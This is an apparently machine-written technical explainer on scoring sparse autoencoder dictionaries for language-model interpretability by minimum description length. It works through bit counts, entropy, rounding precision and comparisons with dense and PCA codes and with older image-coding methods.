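# Minimum description length as a criterion for choosing sparse dictionaries

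## Sparse dictionaries and the usual way of scoring them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called its dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to find out what a language model represents. Before training one, they must decide how long the dictionary should be and how many of its entries can be used at once, and the usual scores help little in choosing the length. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed making both choices with the minimum description length principle, a rule from statistics that the best description of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to send.

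### What an SAE does

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use to test methods, each activation has 768 entries.

Single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Most researchers' working explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. On this view, each concept has a direction in activation space. The directions overlap somewhat, but the overlap does little harm because few concepts are present at any one time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token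 "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

Nobody has the list of concepts for a real model, so an SAE has to estimate the directions from activations alone. The encoder multiplies an activation $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The result is the code $z$, which holds one number per latent, most of them zero. The decoder then multiplies each nonzero number by the direction that belongs to its latent and adds everything up:

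$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width, $D$. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping $z$ sparse. The older method keeps $z$ sparse by penalizing the sum of its strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest values for each input (a "TopK" SAE), so the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly.

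The primer in *Position* (2025) explains that an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by representing it with fewer numbers. An SAE may have far more latents than the activation has entries, but it limits how many can be nonzero at once. Whether this is still compression depends on how one measures the size of the representation.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and Shi and colleagues cite one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million are live. Researchers choose the number of latents, and the survey warns against treating it as a count of the concepts in the model.

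Sparse dictionaries are worth training because a latent that fires on one recognisable concept is useful. Its strength indicates whether the concept is present in the model's processing, and adding or removing its direction can change what the model does. Shi and colleagues review applications of both kinds, including monitoring, steering and the removal of unwanted knowledge. The linear decoder helps here because each active latent adds its own vector to the sum regardless of the other latents' activity. However, a latent can fit a verbal description well even if the network does not use it.

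### Two scores and the curve between them

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its L0 and its reconstruction error. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues divide this error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Others report the share of variance explained, which is one minus that ratio.

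Either number is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so researchers usually train SAEs at several sparsity levels and plot error against L0. A design with a lower curve counts as better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observed in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, that this trade-off had dominated the development of new designs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) still uses it, tabulating L0 and variance explained for SAEs on a small open model, Pythia-160M, at three widths and three sparsity levels. In one group of results, with about 32 active latents, the TopK design explains 90% of the variance and the older ReLU design 84%, which puts TopK ahead on the curve. But separate training runs of the ReLU design agree with each other more closely than those of TopK (0.90 against 0.84 on one of the two agreement measures).

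The curve has a more basic defect for choosing a width, because adding latents can lower L0 without changing the error. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs an activation with 40 active latents, and we add one new latent whose direction is the sum of those 40, weighted as they were for that activation. The new latent alone gives the same reconstruction, and every other activation keeps its old code, so the average L0 falls while the error stays the same. Repeating this for every activation leads to a dictionary with one latent per stored example and an L0 of 1.

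Such a dictionary is a lookup table. Its code for an activation is only an entry number, which doesn't show what the activation shares with any other, so there is nothing in the dictionary to understand. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent can reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Karvonen and colleagues give the same example.

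Scoring dictionaries by error and sparsity alone favors wider ones even at the finite widths used in practice, though training may not find a dictionary that permits a sparser code. Gao and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts error from width and the number of active latents in SAEs trained on GPT-4. Solving their equation for equal error, a calculation they do not report, shows that doubling the width from about 131,000 to 262,000 latents reduces the number of active latents needed from 32 to about 23. A second doubling reduces it to 17 or 18, again at the same predicted error.

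Dictionary width has effects that the curve doesn't show. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction improved and a language model could describe single latents more accurately. For most designs, however, the scores for keeping separate concepts in separate latents got worse.

Even at a fixed width, the curve can rank a worse dictionary above a better one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy problem with 50 known concepts, of which 11 are present on an average input, and compared a trained SAE with one built from the true directions. With both held to an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88. The trained SAE had the lower error because it blended concepts that tend to occur together into the same latent, which recovers some of what the missing latents would have supplied. The data are synthetic and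 the directions are perpendicular, so the size of the effect may differ in language models.

*SAEBench* responded to such problems by adding metrics, for a total of eight. But nobody can check these metrics against the true concepts of a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls them proxies and tests six of the suite's evaluations on synthetic activations, where the right answer is known.

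### Bits and entropy

Gao and colleagues remarked in passing that it is unfair to compare errors across widths, because a wider SAE has "a looser information bottleneck". This suggests a different remedy. An active latent conveys its identity as well as its strength, and identifying one latent out of a million takes more information than identifying one out of a thousand, but L0 counts each as one.

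Information theory measures this in bits. Suppose a sender reports, for each input, whether a certain latent fired. Answering yes or no takes one bit per input, and if the latent fires half the time, no scheme does better on average. If it fires on 1 input in 100, the sender can use fewer bits by reporting only the inputs where it fired. In 1,000 inputs there will be about 10 firings, and giving the position of each takes about 10 bits, so the message is about 100 bits long instead of 1,000. The best possible code needs about 81 bits, or 0.08 per input.

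That floor is the entropy. When sender and receiver both know the probabilities, an event of probability $p$ ideally costs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare events get long code words and common events short ones. Here a firing costs 6.64 bits and a silence 0.0145 bits, which average to

$$0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.08$$

A fraction of a bit makes sense as an average, since one code word can cover a long run of inputs.

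The same arithmetic distinguishes dictionaries with equal L0. With 1,000 latents of this kind, 10 fire on an average input, and a sender who codes each latent separately needs 81 bits per input to specify which ones. With 100,000 latents that each fire on 1 input in 10,000, 10 still fire on average, but specifying which ones takes 147 bits.

### The shortest complete message

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) states the principle broadly as the idea that the best explanation for a set of data is given by its shortest description. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, together with its simplest form, the two-part code. The sender transmits a model, then the data encoded with the help of that model, and the aim is to minimise the total length. A crude model is short but leaves much of the data to be described separately, while a model that has memorised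 the data is about as long as the data itself. The total is usually shortest somewhere in between, where any further detail would add more to the length of the model than it would remove from the length of the encoded data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to SAEs by imagining that someone wants to send activations to a friend. For each activation the sender transmits the code, meaning which latents are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder, once, and the friend uses it to turn every code back into an approximate activation. The approximation must stay within a tolerance chosen beforehand. That tolerance can apply to the reconstruction error, or to the damage done to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. The description length is then

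$$\mathrm{DL} = \text{bits for the codes} + \text{bits for the decoder}$$

and among all SAEs within the tolerance, the criterion selects the one with the smallest total. Since the codes pile up with every activation while the decoder goes over only once, the proposal neglects the second term for large datasets. As a rough bound on the first, it charges each active latent for its strength and for its place in the dictionary.

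Description length, measured in bits, replaces L0 on one axis of the old plot, and error stays on the other. The SAEs that no other SAE beats on both measures form what the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* calls the "(loss, DL)-Pareto curve". Sparsity still helps, because fewer active latents mean fewer things to send, but extra width now adds bits. Keeping error as a measure also has a drawback. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy problem, the blending comes from the pressure to reduce error when L0 is too low, and a loose error tolerance could presumably reward blending here as well.

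Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the new criterion usually rules out the lookup table. They give a description length of 13,993 bits per token for a GPT-2 lookup table, against 1,405 for a typical SAE. Their table has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and naming one entry takes 1,999 bits. When a reader could not reproduce the 13,993 figure, they explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, the number of bits in a rounded strength. But a single active latent needs its strength only once, so the 7 bits should be added, which gives about 2,006.

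The larger difficulty is that nobody would store every possible sequence. A table of one million activations that actually occurred needs only about 20 bits to name an entry, far fewer than any ordinary SAE needs. Counting only the codes would therefore favour memorising. But the table will rarely hold a close match for an activation outside it, so its error on fresh data exceeds any strict tolerance. Sending the table also means sending the activations themselves, so the decoder's bits per activation do not shrink as more activations are stored. According to a footnote in the forum version, such solutions "cannot always" be strictly ruled out, since the outcome depends on the tolerance and the dataset.

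Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had earlier suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations and measured simplicity by the total information in the sparse codes and the dictionary. On synthetic data in 32 dimensions, the best combinations of error and information occurred when the dictionary's width matched the true number of directions. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like preliminary ones a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and colleagues later looked for a similar minimum in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits.

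Minimum description length has not become a standard score for sparse dictionaries. None of the eight metrics in *SAEBench* uses it, although, according to the paper's list of contributions, Ayonrinde, Karvonen and Rager explored an evaluation of this kind. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) does measure how concise an SAE's explanation is by the number of bits needed for the latents. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) covers a separate technique, description-length probing. This technique measures how easily a given label can be read from activations by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

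Whether it is worth counting bits instead of active latents depends on which widths, sparsities and kinds of latents the criterion selects, and on whether people find the selected dictionary easier to understand. A dictionary that takes fewer bits to send is not necessarily easier to understand.

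## Counting the bits of a sparse code

To decode an activation, the receiver needs to know which latents are active and how strongly each one fires. Ayonrinde and colleagues put an upper limit on the number of bits this takes:

$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

If both sides number the latents from 1 to $D$, naming one takes $\log_2 D$ bits. $B$ is the precision, the number of bits used for each rounded strength. Silent latents take no bits, because the receiver sets every latent missing from the list to zero.

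Ayonrinde and colleagues use as their example an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, one of twelve that Bloom (2024) released with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. On an average token, about 65 of its 25,000 latents are active. Identifying one latent among the 25,000 takes 14.6 bits. They allow 7 bits for each strength, because SAE strengths are never negative and an 8-bit number can drop its sign bit. Each active latent therefore takes 21.6 bits, and the whole code takes about 1,405 bits per token. Of these, 950 bits identify the latents and 455 give their strengths.

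L0 therefore leaves out about two-thirds of the information in the message. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also treats SAEs as a form of lossy compression, but measures message length by the number of active latents, so each one adds the same length in a dictionary of any width. When length is measured in bits, doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. This adds 65 bits in the GPT-2 example, so a dictionary twice as wide has the shorter code only if it reaches the same error with at least three fewer active latents.

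The formula is also used outside interpretability. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies it to models that exchange internal activations, to estimate how much data they would send as SAE codes. Its SAE has 4,096 latents, so each index takes 12 bits.

### Leaving out the order

The formula pays for information that the decoder doesn't need. A list has an order, but the decoder adds up the vectors of the active latents and gets the same sum in any order. There are 65! ways to order 65 latents, so specifying one of them wastes $\log_2(65!)$, or about 302 bits. The receiver only needs to know which set of 65 latents is active. The number of possible sets is "$D$ choose $L_0$", and picking one takes

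$$\log_2\binom{25{,}000}{65} \approx 647 \text{ bits}$$

The total falls by more than a fifth, from 1,405 bits to about 1,100, while the SAE and its error stay the same. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their numbers.

When few latents are active, specifying the set takes close to $L_0 \log_2(eD/L_0)$ bits, with $e \approx 2.718$. The number of bits per active latent therefore depends on the ratio of width to L0. Leaving out the order saves 2.8 bits per latent with 16 active latents, 4.6 with 65 and 6.6 with 256. The simple bound ignores this saving, so it overstates the length of denser codes more than that of sparser ones. Comparing dictionaries with it unfairly favors sparse, wide ones.

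L0 is an average, so the sender must also state how many latents are active on each token. A count of up to 255 fits into 8 bits, which adds little to the total here.

Keeping the order can be worthwhile if it carries useful information. *Compressing Word Embeddings* (2015) proposes listing the positions in a sparse vector from the strongest value to the weakest. The receiver then needs only the largest value and the ratio between each value and the next, which is typically between 70% and 100%. With 3 bits per ratio, as in the paper's example, the strengths in the GPT-2 code would take about 199 bits instead of 455. The ordered list of latents would still take 950 bits, for a total of about 1,150. That is close to the total for the unordered set, although the two codes round the strengths differently.

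### Using what is known about each latent

So far every latent costs the same to name, and every strength gets 7 bits. A sender and receiver who know how often each latent fires, and which strengths are common, can do better by giving frequent events short code words. Ayonrinde and colleagues round the strengths, count how often each latent takes each rounded value (zero included), and add up the entropies of all latents:

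$$\mathrm{DL} = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{\alpha} p^i_\alpha \log_2\frac{1}{p^i_\alpha}$$

Here $p^i_\alpha$ is the share of inputs on which latent $i$ has the rounded value $\alpha$. The sum treats each latent separately, which fits their requirement that people can understand each latent on its own.

For a latent that fires with probability $p_i$, the inner sum splits into

$$h(p_i) + p_i H_i$$

where $h(p_i)$ is the cost of reporting whether the latent fired and $H_i$ is the entropy of its strength when it does. A latent that fires on 1 input in 100 costs 0.08 bits per input to report as on or off. If its strengths spread evenly over 32 values, each firing takes another 5 bits, which adds 0.05 bits per input.

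If all 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 example fired equally often, each would fire on 0.26% of tokens, and the on-off reports would add up to 652 bits. This is slightly more than the 647 bits for the unordered set because the reports also encode how many latents are active.

Unequal firing rates shorten the code. In SAEs that Bloom considers healthy, most latents fire between once in 1,000 tokens and once in 10,000 or 100,000, and few fire more than once in 100. The average latent at layer 8 fires once in about 375 tokens, so a minority of latents that fire more often probably accounts for much of the firing. Suppose three-quarters of the latents fire once in 2,000 tokens and the other quarter once in 112. L0 is still 65, but the on-off reports now take only 575 bits.

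Uneven strengths also reduce the number of bits needed. Suppose the frequency of firings falls off exponentially with strength, and the average strength is one-tenth of the largest. At a precision of 128 levels, a fixed-length code uses 7 bits for each strength, while the entropy is about 5.1 bits.

| Way of counting | Which latents | How strongly | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | 950 | 455 | 1,405 |
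| Unordered set | 647 | 455 | 1,102 |
| Latents coded separately, equal firing rates | 652 | 455 | 1,107 |
| The same, with the unequal rates above | 575 | 455 | 1,030 |
| The same, with exponential strengths as well | 575 | 333 | 908 |

Only the first total comes from Ayonrinde and colleagues. The others are calculations. The last two depend on assumed distributions, so they illustrate how large the savings could be but don't measure the savings in Bloom's SAE.

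In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive the same split into an on-off part and a strength part for the ReLU activations inside language models, which they compress to save memory during training. They too drop the sign, going from 8 bits to 7. Their formula assumes that all entries are independent, fire equally often and use the available strengths evenly, as in the third row of the table. They prove that the formula gives an upper bound on the entropy of real activations, because uneven strengths and correlations between entries can only lower it.

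Only a suitable code brings the bit count down to the entropy. The storage format in *BitSparse* uses one bit per entry to mark whether it is zero, which works well enough when 93% of entries are zero, as Zhu and colleagues measured in the language model Nemotron-H. For an SAE with 25,000 latents, the same scheme would use 25,000 bits per token to encode information with an entropy of at most 652 bits.

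Anthropic's 2023 measure of total information was cruder than summing a separate entropy for each latent. It used a single 100-bin histogram for all the entries of the code, with the top bin set by the largest entry in any of the experiments. Rare and common latents therefore share the same code words. With the unequal firing rates assumed above, the on-off part would take 652 bits instead of 575.

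However, separate histograms need a lot of data. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens will fire about ten times in a sample of a million. Ten firings fill at most ten bins, so the measured entropy of the strength cannot exceed 3.3 bits, even if the true entropy is 7 bits. Since wide dictionaries tend to have more rare latents, a small sample makes their codes look shorter than they are.

### Rounding the strengths

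The number of bits needed to send a strength depends on how precisely the sender reports it. Ayonrinde and colleagues find the precision by rounding the strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance.

The effect on reconstruction error is easy to estimate. If the sender rounds to steps of width $\delta$, the rounding error lies between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$, and its average square is $\delta^2/12$. When the latents' directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the errors of the active latents add up to

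$$\text{added squared error} \approx L_0\,\frac{\delta^2}{12}$$

Each extra bit of precision halves $\delta$, which cuts the rounding error to a quarter but adds one bit per active latent to the description. The first few bits remove most of the rounding error, and the remainder soon becomes too small to matter next to the SAE's own error.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues used roughly 5 bits per nonzero strength. Rounding changed the error by about 0.0001 on average, against a tolerance of 0.0150. The error also varied by about this much among the SAEs they were comparing, so finer rounding would have helped little.

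The 7 bits in the GPT-2 example, by contrast, are an assumption borrowed from ordinary 8-bit storage. If 5 bits were enough there too, the simple bound would fall to about 1,275 bits and the total for the unordered set to about 970. The choice of precision therefore shifts the result by 130 bits, less than the order of the list does.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the same step width for all latents. A reader of the forum version asked whether this wastes bits, since some latents might only be on or off while the model uses the exact strength of others, and suggested removing bits from the latents where they mattered least. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that the entropy already reflects this difference, because an on-off latent has at most one bit of entropy.

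This works because the step width sets the bins of the histogram, and the number of bits needed to send a latent's strength depends on how many bins the latent uses. Suppose the bins are 0.5 wide and a latent always fires with a strength between 3.9 and 4.1. All its firings fall into the bin around 4, so once the receiver knows that it fired, its strength takes no further bits. Another latent with the same step width, whose firings spread evenly over 32 bins, needs 5 bits for the strength of each firing.

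An on-off latent gets the short code only if its strength is nearly constant, though. If its strength varies widely but the rest of the network responds only to whether it is on, the histogram still includes the variation, and the latent takes as many bits as one whose strength matters. The reader's scheme could save those bits if the tolerance applied to the model's predictions. If the tolerance applies to reconstruction error, separate step widths help less, at least when all directions have the same length, because a given rounding error in any latent then changes the reconstruction by the same amount.

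### The sparse extreme

The GPT-2 example compares the SAE with two extremes, a lookup table and the raw activation. The published figure of 13,993 bits for the table made its code look ten times as long as the SAE's. The corrected figure of about 2,006 bits is only 1.4 times the SAE's 1,405 bits, or 1.8 times the 1,102 bits for the unordered set. When a reader questioned the published figure, Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that the table's code is longer than the SAE's even if one counts only the 1,999 bits for naming an entry.

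But this ordering holds only for a table of every possible sequence. A table of only the activations that occurred would have a far shorter code than the SAE if we didn't count the bits needed to send the table.

A table with the right structure can be a good dictionary. At layer 0, the activation is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position in the text. A dictionary holding GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors and the 128 position vectors in use would reconstruct every such activation exactly, with two active latents that always have strength 1. Naming the token takes 15.6 bits and naming the position takes 7, so the code is about 23 bits long. Bloom's SAE for layer 0 has half as many latents, with about 12 active on an average token. By the simple bound, its code takes 264 bits, and it leaves 0.85% of the variance unexplained. Code length therefore strongly favors the first dictionary,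 which is also easier to understand because each latent stands for one token or one position. We know the correct dictionary here only because the network has not yet done anything to these activations.

### The dense extreme at equal error

At the dense extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending all 768 entries of the activation directly at 7 bits each, or 5,376 bits per token. Because the entries can be negative, each should also have a sign bit, which brings the total to 6,144. Either way, the SAE's code looks about a quarter as long.

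Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while they treat the dense and sparse extremes as lossless. The mismatch is large. For Gaussian entries, an ideal code with 7 bits per entry would leave about 0.006% of the variance unexplained, roughly a thousandth of the 7% the SAE leaves.

A dense code that is allowed the same error as the SAE needs far fewer bits. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest average number of bits with which any code can keep the error below a chosen limit. For a Gaussian number, an error of 7% of its variance takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$, or about 1.92 bits. Allowing this error in each of the 768 entries gives

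$$\frac{768}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.07} \approx 1{,}473 \text{ bits}$$

An ideal dense code never needs more bits than this Gaussian estimate, because a Gaussian takes the most bits of any distribution with the same variance. Unequal variances or correlations between entries reduce the number further. At equal error, the SAE's 1,405 bits are therefore at most 5% fewer than an ideal dense code needs, and the 1,102 bits for the unordered set are at most 25% fewer.

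Unequal variances could even make the dense code shorter than the sparse one. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first component captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. A code can then use more bits for the components with more variance. If the variance of the components fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the 1,473 bits would drop to about 930.

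These ideal figures are hard to reach because the code has to pack many activations into one long message whose parts cannot be decoded separately. Rounding each component separately, as the SAE count does with each latent, adds up to a quarter of a bit per component, or about 200 bits in all. The SAE's 1,102 bits are also an upper limit, since that figure is calculated without using firing rates. Comparing two upper limits cannot establish which code is shorter, but it does show that most of the published fourfold advantage came from comparing codes with very different errors.

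A shorter dense code would not be easier to understand either, because the Gaussian formula depends on the variances of the principal components and not on whether the axes mean anything. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) raises a similar problem with a related training objective, whose value does not change if one rotates the representations and their subspaces together. Optimizing it therefore need not produce sparse representations, so the paper adds sparsity as a separate aim.

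The 93% is a doubtful basis for comparison. According to Bloom's training log, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, he divided the squared error by the overall variance. A reader who tried to reproduce his results noticed that he had not subtracted the average activation first, which inflates the explained share. Bloom repeated the calculation with the subtraction and reported very similar values.

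A single direction can also dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2 one block before the layer in the example, because a few entries take enormous values on certain tokens. On such data, a sender could bring the unexplained variance below 7% by transmitting only the first component, using two or three bits per token. The component's share depends on which tokens are included, so it may be much smaller in Bloom's data. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text lowers the share from 97% to 3%.

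Delisle and Tan therefore measure the error outside this component. Their SAEs for GPT-2 have 3,072 latents, of which 64 are active, and leave about 14% of the remaining variance unexplained. If 7 bits per strength are enough, the simple bound gives 1,189 bits and the unordered set about 890. By Shannon's formula, an ideal dense code with the same error needs at most about 1,100 bits, including roughly 8 for the dominant component. The unordered set's code is thus up to a fifth shorter than the dense code, but uneven variance among the other components could again remove the difference.

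Delisle and Tan also compared their SAEs directly with PCA, allowing each 64 coefficients. The SAEs reconstructed the remaining variance better than the first 64 components and beat an adaptive version of PCA, which presumably picks the 64 most useful components for each activation.

However, 64 coefficients take a different number of bits in each method. The first 64 components are the same for every activation, so the sender does not have to specify them. At 8 bits each, sign included, their coefficients take 512 bits, against about 890 for the SAE. The difference is enough to send some 47 more components. The adaptive version is closer to the SAE because the sender must also specify which 64 of the 768 components it uses, which takes about 314 bits and brings the total to 826.

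The SAE's lead over the adaptive version is therefore the better evidence that a learned dictionary compresses activations more efficiently than principal components do. But a good PCA code would use more bits for components with large variance and fewer for the others, instead of 8 bits for every coefficient, and it might then match the SAE.

No one seems to have published a comparison of an SAE with such a code at equal error or an equal number of bits. The experiments in the study of communicating vision-language models also don't compare the SAE with dense and low-rank codes of the same length.

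## Counting the error and the dictionary as well

With a fixed tolerance and a large dataset, the SAE proposal counts only the bits for the code. Ramírez and Sapiro designed an older version of the criterion for images in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (2010) and developed it further in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). It also counts the bits for the error and the dictionary, which the sender transmits with the code so that the receiver can recover the data exactly.

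### A message in three parts

Ramírez and Sapiro cut grey-scale images into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and approximate each patch by a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. The patterns correspond to the directions in an SAE's dictionary. Unlike an SAE's strengths, the weights can be negative, and a search procedure finds them instead of a trained encoder. The total length is

$$L = L(\text{error}) + L(\text{code}) + L(\text{dictionary})$$

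The code consists of the number of active patterns, the unordered set of those patterns, and a sign and a strength for each. Strengths are rounded to steps of 16, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, because finer steps gave no practical advantage.

The error is whatever remains after subtracting the weighted sum from the patch. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the sender can round the error to whole numbers without losing anything. Small errors get short code words. If the error were Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, an error of size $e$ would take

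$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}$$

more bits than an error of zero. Squared error thus turns into a number of bits, at a rate of one bit for every $1.39\,\sigma^2$. This makes a tolerance unnecessary, because an extra active pattern is worth sending only if it removes more bits from the error than it adds to the code.

Part of the error comes from the dictionary's failure to fit the image, and such errors are occasionally large. Ramírez and Sapiro therefore use a distribution with heavier tails, under which a few large errors take far fewer bits than under a Gaussian. In the 2010 experiments, training the dictionary with an approximation to this measure of error gave 4.08 bits per pixel, only slightly better than the 4.12 from training it with squared error.

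For the dictionary, the sender rounds each number to steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patches. More data justify a finer dictionary because a rounding error in a pattern recurs in every patch that uses it. The 2010 paper counts $\log_2 n$ bits per number, but at this step width, numbers between −1 and 1 need only about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n + 1$ bits. The later paper counts $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$. Its method also predicts each pixel of a pattern from its neighbours and sends only the difference, so smooth patterns take fewer bits. This doesn't work for SAEs because the entries of an activation have no natural neighbours.

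### Choosing sparsity and size without tuned parameters

To encode a patch, the algorithm starts with no active patterns. At each step it tries changing the weight of each pattern in turn, computes the resulting total message length, and keeps the change that gives the shortest message. It stops when no change makes the message shorter. The number of active patterns can therefore vary from patch to patch, whereas a TopK SAE uses the same number for every input.

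A similar search sets the dictionary's size. The forward version starts with an empty dictionary, adds a pattern that captures as much of the remaining error as possible, and retrains. It keeps adding patterns this way until a new one takes more bits than it saves. The backward version starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used patterns for as long as the total number of bits falls.

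On a large collection of photographs, the backward search reduced 256 patterns to 250, and the resulting code took 4.1 bits per pixel on test images, compared with 8 uncompressed. Ramírez and Sapiro then ran three searches on a single test photograph of boats:

| Search | Patterns selected | Bits per pixel | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 seconds |
| Forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 seconds |
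| Forward, with partial retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 seconds |

The longest message is less than 2% longer than the shortest, yet the dictionaries differ in size by a factor of more than eight. Either the total length hardly depends on dictionary size over this range, or the forward searches got stuck before reaching better dictionaries. In both cases, the number of patterns selected depends on the search as much as on the image. Anyone who uses description length to choose an SAE's width should therefore report how much the total length changes around the minimum, as well as where the minimum is.

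Ramírez and Sapiro tested the selected dictionaries for noise removal on four images at two noise levels. They compared the results with K-SVD, a standard method that needs several hand-set parameters, using peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. Averages calculated from their published scores for the eight tests put the version without tuned parameters within 0.5 decibels of K-SVD. An earlier denoiser based on minimum description length scored 3.2 decibels lower than K-SVD.

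They also tested a variant that looks for the shortest code whose error stays below a limit set by the noise level, which is close to what Ayonrinde and colleagues do with SAEs. This variant came within 0.1 decibels of K-SVD. Limiting the error therefore worked slightly better than coding it, but here the noise level was known and could be used to set the limit.

For classification, they learned one dictionary per texture and assigned each patch of a mosaic to the texture whose dictionary described it in the fewest bits. This was right 77% of the time. A single patch gives a noisy comparison because training minimises the average description length over many patches. Averaging the description lengths over all patches within 20 pixels raised the success rate to 95.3%, comparable to the best methods of the time.

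When the code needed fewer bits to name a pattern that neighbouring patches had used, denoising improved by up to 0.2 decibels and classification by 1%. The SAE proposal codes each token's activation separately, although latents that fire on one token may well be more likely to fire on the next.

These are tests of compression and prediction. Ramírez and Sapiro did not ask whether people could understand the patterns.

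### When the dictionary can be ignored

The dictionary in the GPT-2 example has 25,000 directions with 768 entries each, or 19.2 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, the dictionary takes about 307 million bits. Spread over a million tokens, it adds 307 bits per token to a code of 1,102 bits per token, but over a billion tokens it adds only 0.3 bits per token.

Sixteen bits per number is a reasonable assumption. Ramírez and Sapiro's rounding rule gives about 11 bits for a million tokens and 16 for a billion. With 11 bits, the dictionary would still add 211 bits per token in the smaller dataset.

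Ignoring the dictionary is therefore safe for this SAE if the dataset is large enough, but it is less safe for wider dictionaries. A dictionary with 16 million latents, the width of the largest one trained on GPT-4, would add 197 bits per token over a billion tokens even if each direction had only 768 entries. The dictionary term also matters in the digits experiment. The standard training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so every 1,000 latents add about 209 bits per image at 16 bits per number.

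Rare latents are the most affected. Describing one direction takes 12,288 bits, so a latent is worth including only if it saves at least that many bits over all its firings. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires ten times in a million, so it would have to save 1,229 bits per firing, which is more than the whole code of a token. In a billion tokens it fires 10,000 times and needs to save only 1.2 bits per firing. The complete version would therefore leave out most rare latents on a small dataset and include them as the dataset grows, so whether a rare concept gets its own latent depends partly on how much text the experimenter encodes.

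### Why the tolerance matters

If the description length leaves out the bits needed to encode the error, the experimenter has to choose how much error to tolerate, and that choice can change which dictionary is preferred. Consider a dictionary of 1,000 reusable parts and another of a million stored examples. If each strength takes 5 bits, encoding the index and strength of an active latent takes about 15 bits with the first dictionary and 25 with the second. Suppose each part removes 30% of the remaining error, while the best-matching stored example removes 70% of the error and each further example removes only 5% of what is left.

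With invented numbers, suppose the tolerance is 30% of the original error. The first dictionary then needs four parts and 60 bits, while the second needs only one stored example and 25 bits. At a tolerance of 20%, the first needs five parts and 75 bits, while the second needs nine examples and 225 bits. The curves of error against bits cross between these two points, so a loose tolerance can favour memorising even when a strict one rules it out.

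A reader of the forum version of the SAE proposal asked whether the curves of real SAEs cross in this way. The reader pointed out that if one SAE were better at every number of bits, the choice between them wouldn't depend on a threshold. If the curves do cross, one SAE might supply coarse information and another the details, which could reveal a hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues answered that they expected crossings between SAEs with a fixed number of bits per input but had not tested this rigorously. They preferred a single SAE, perhaps with a hierarchical code, to a collection at different resolutions.

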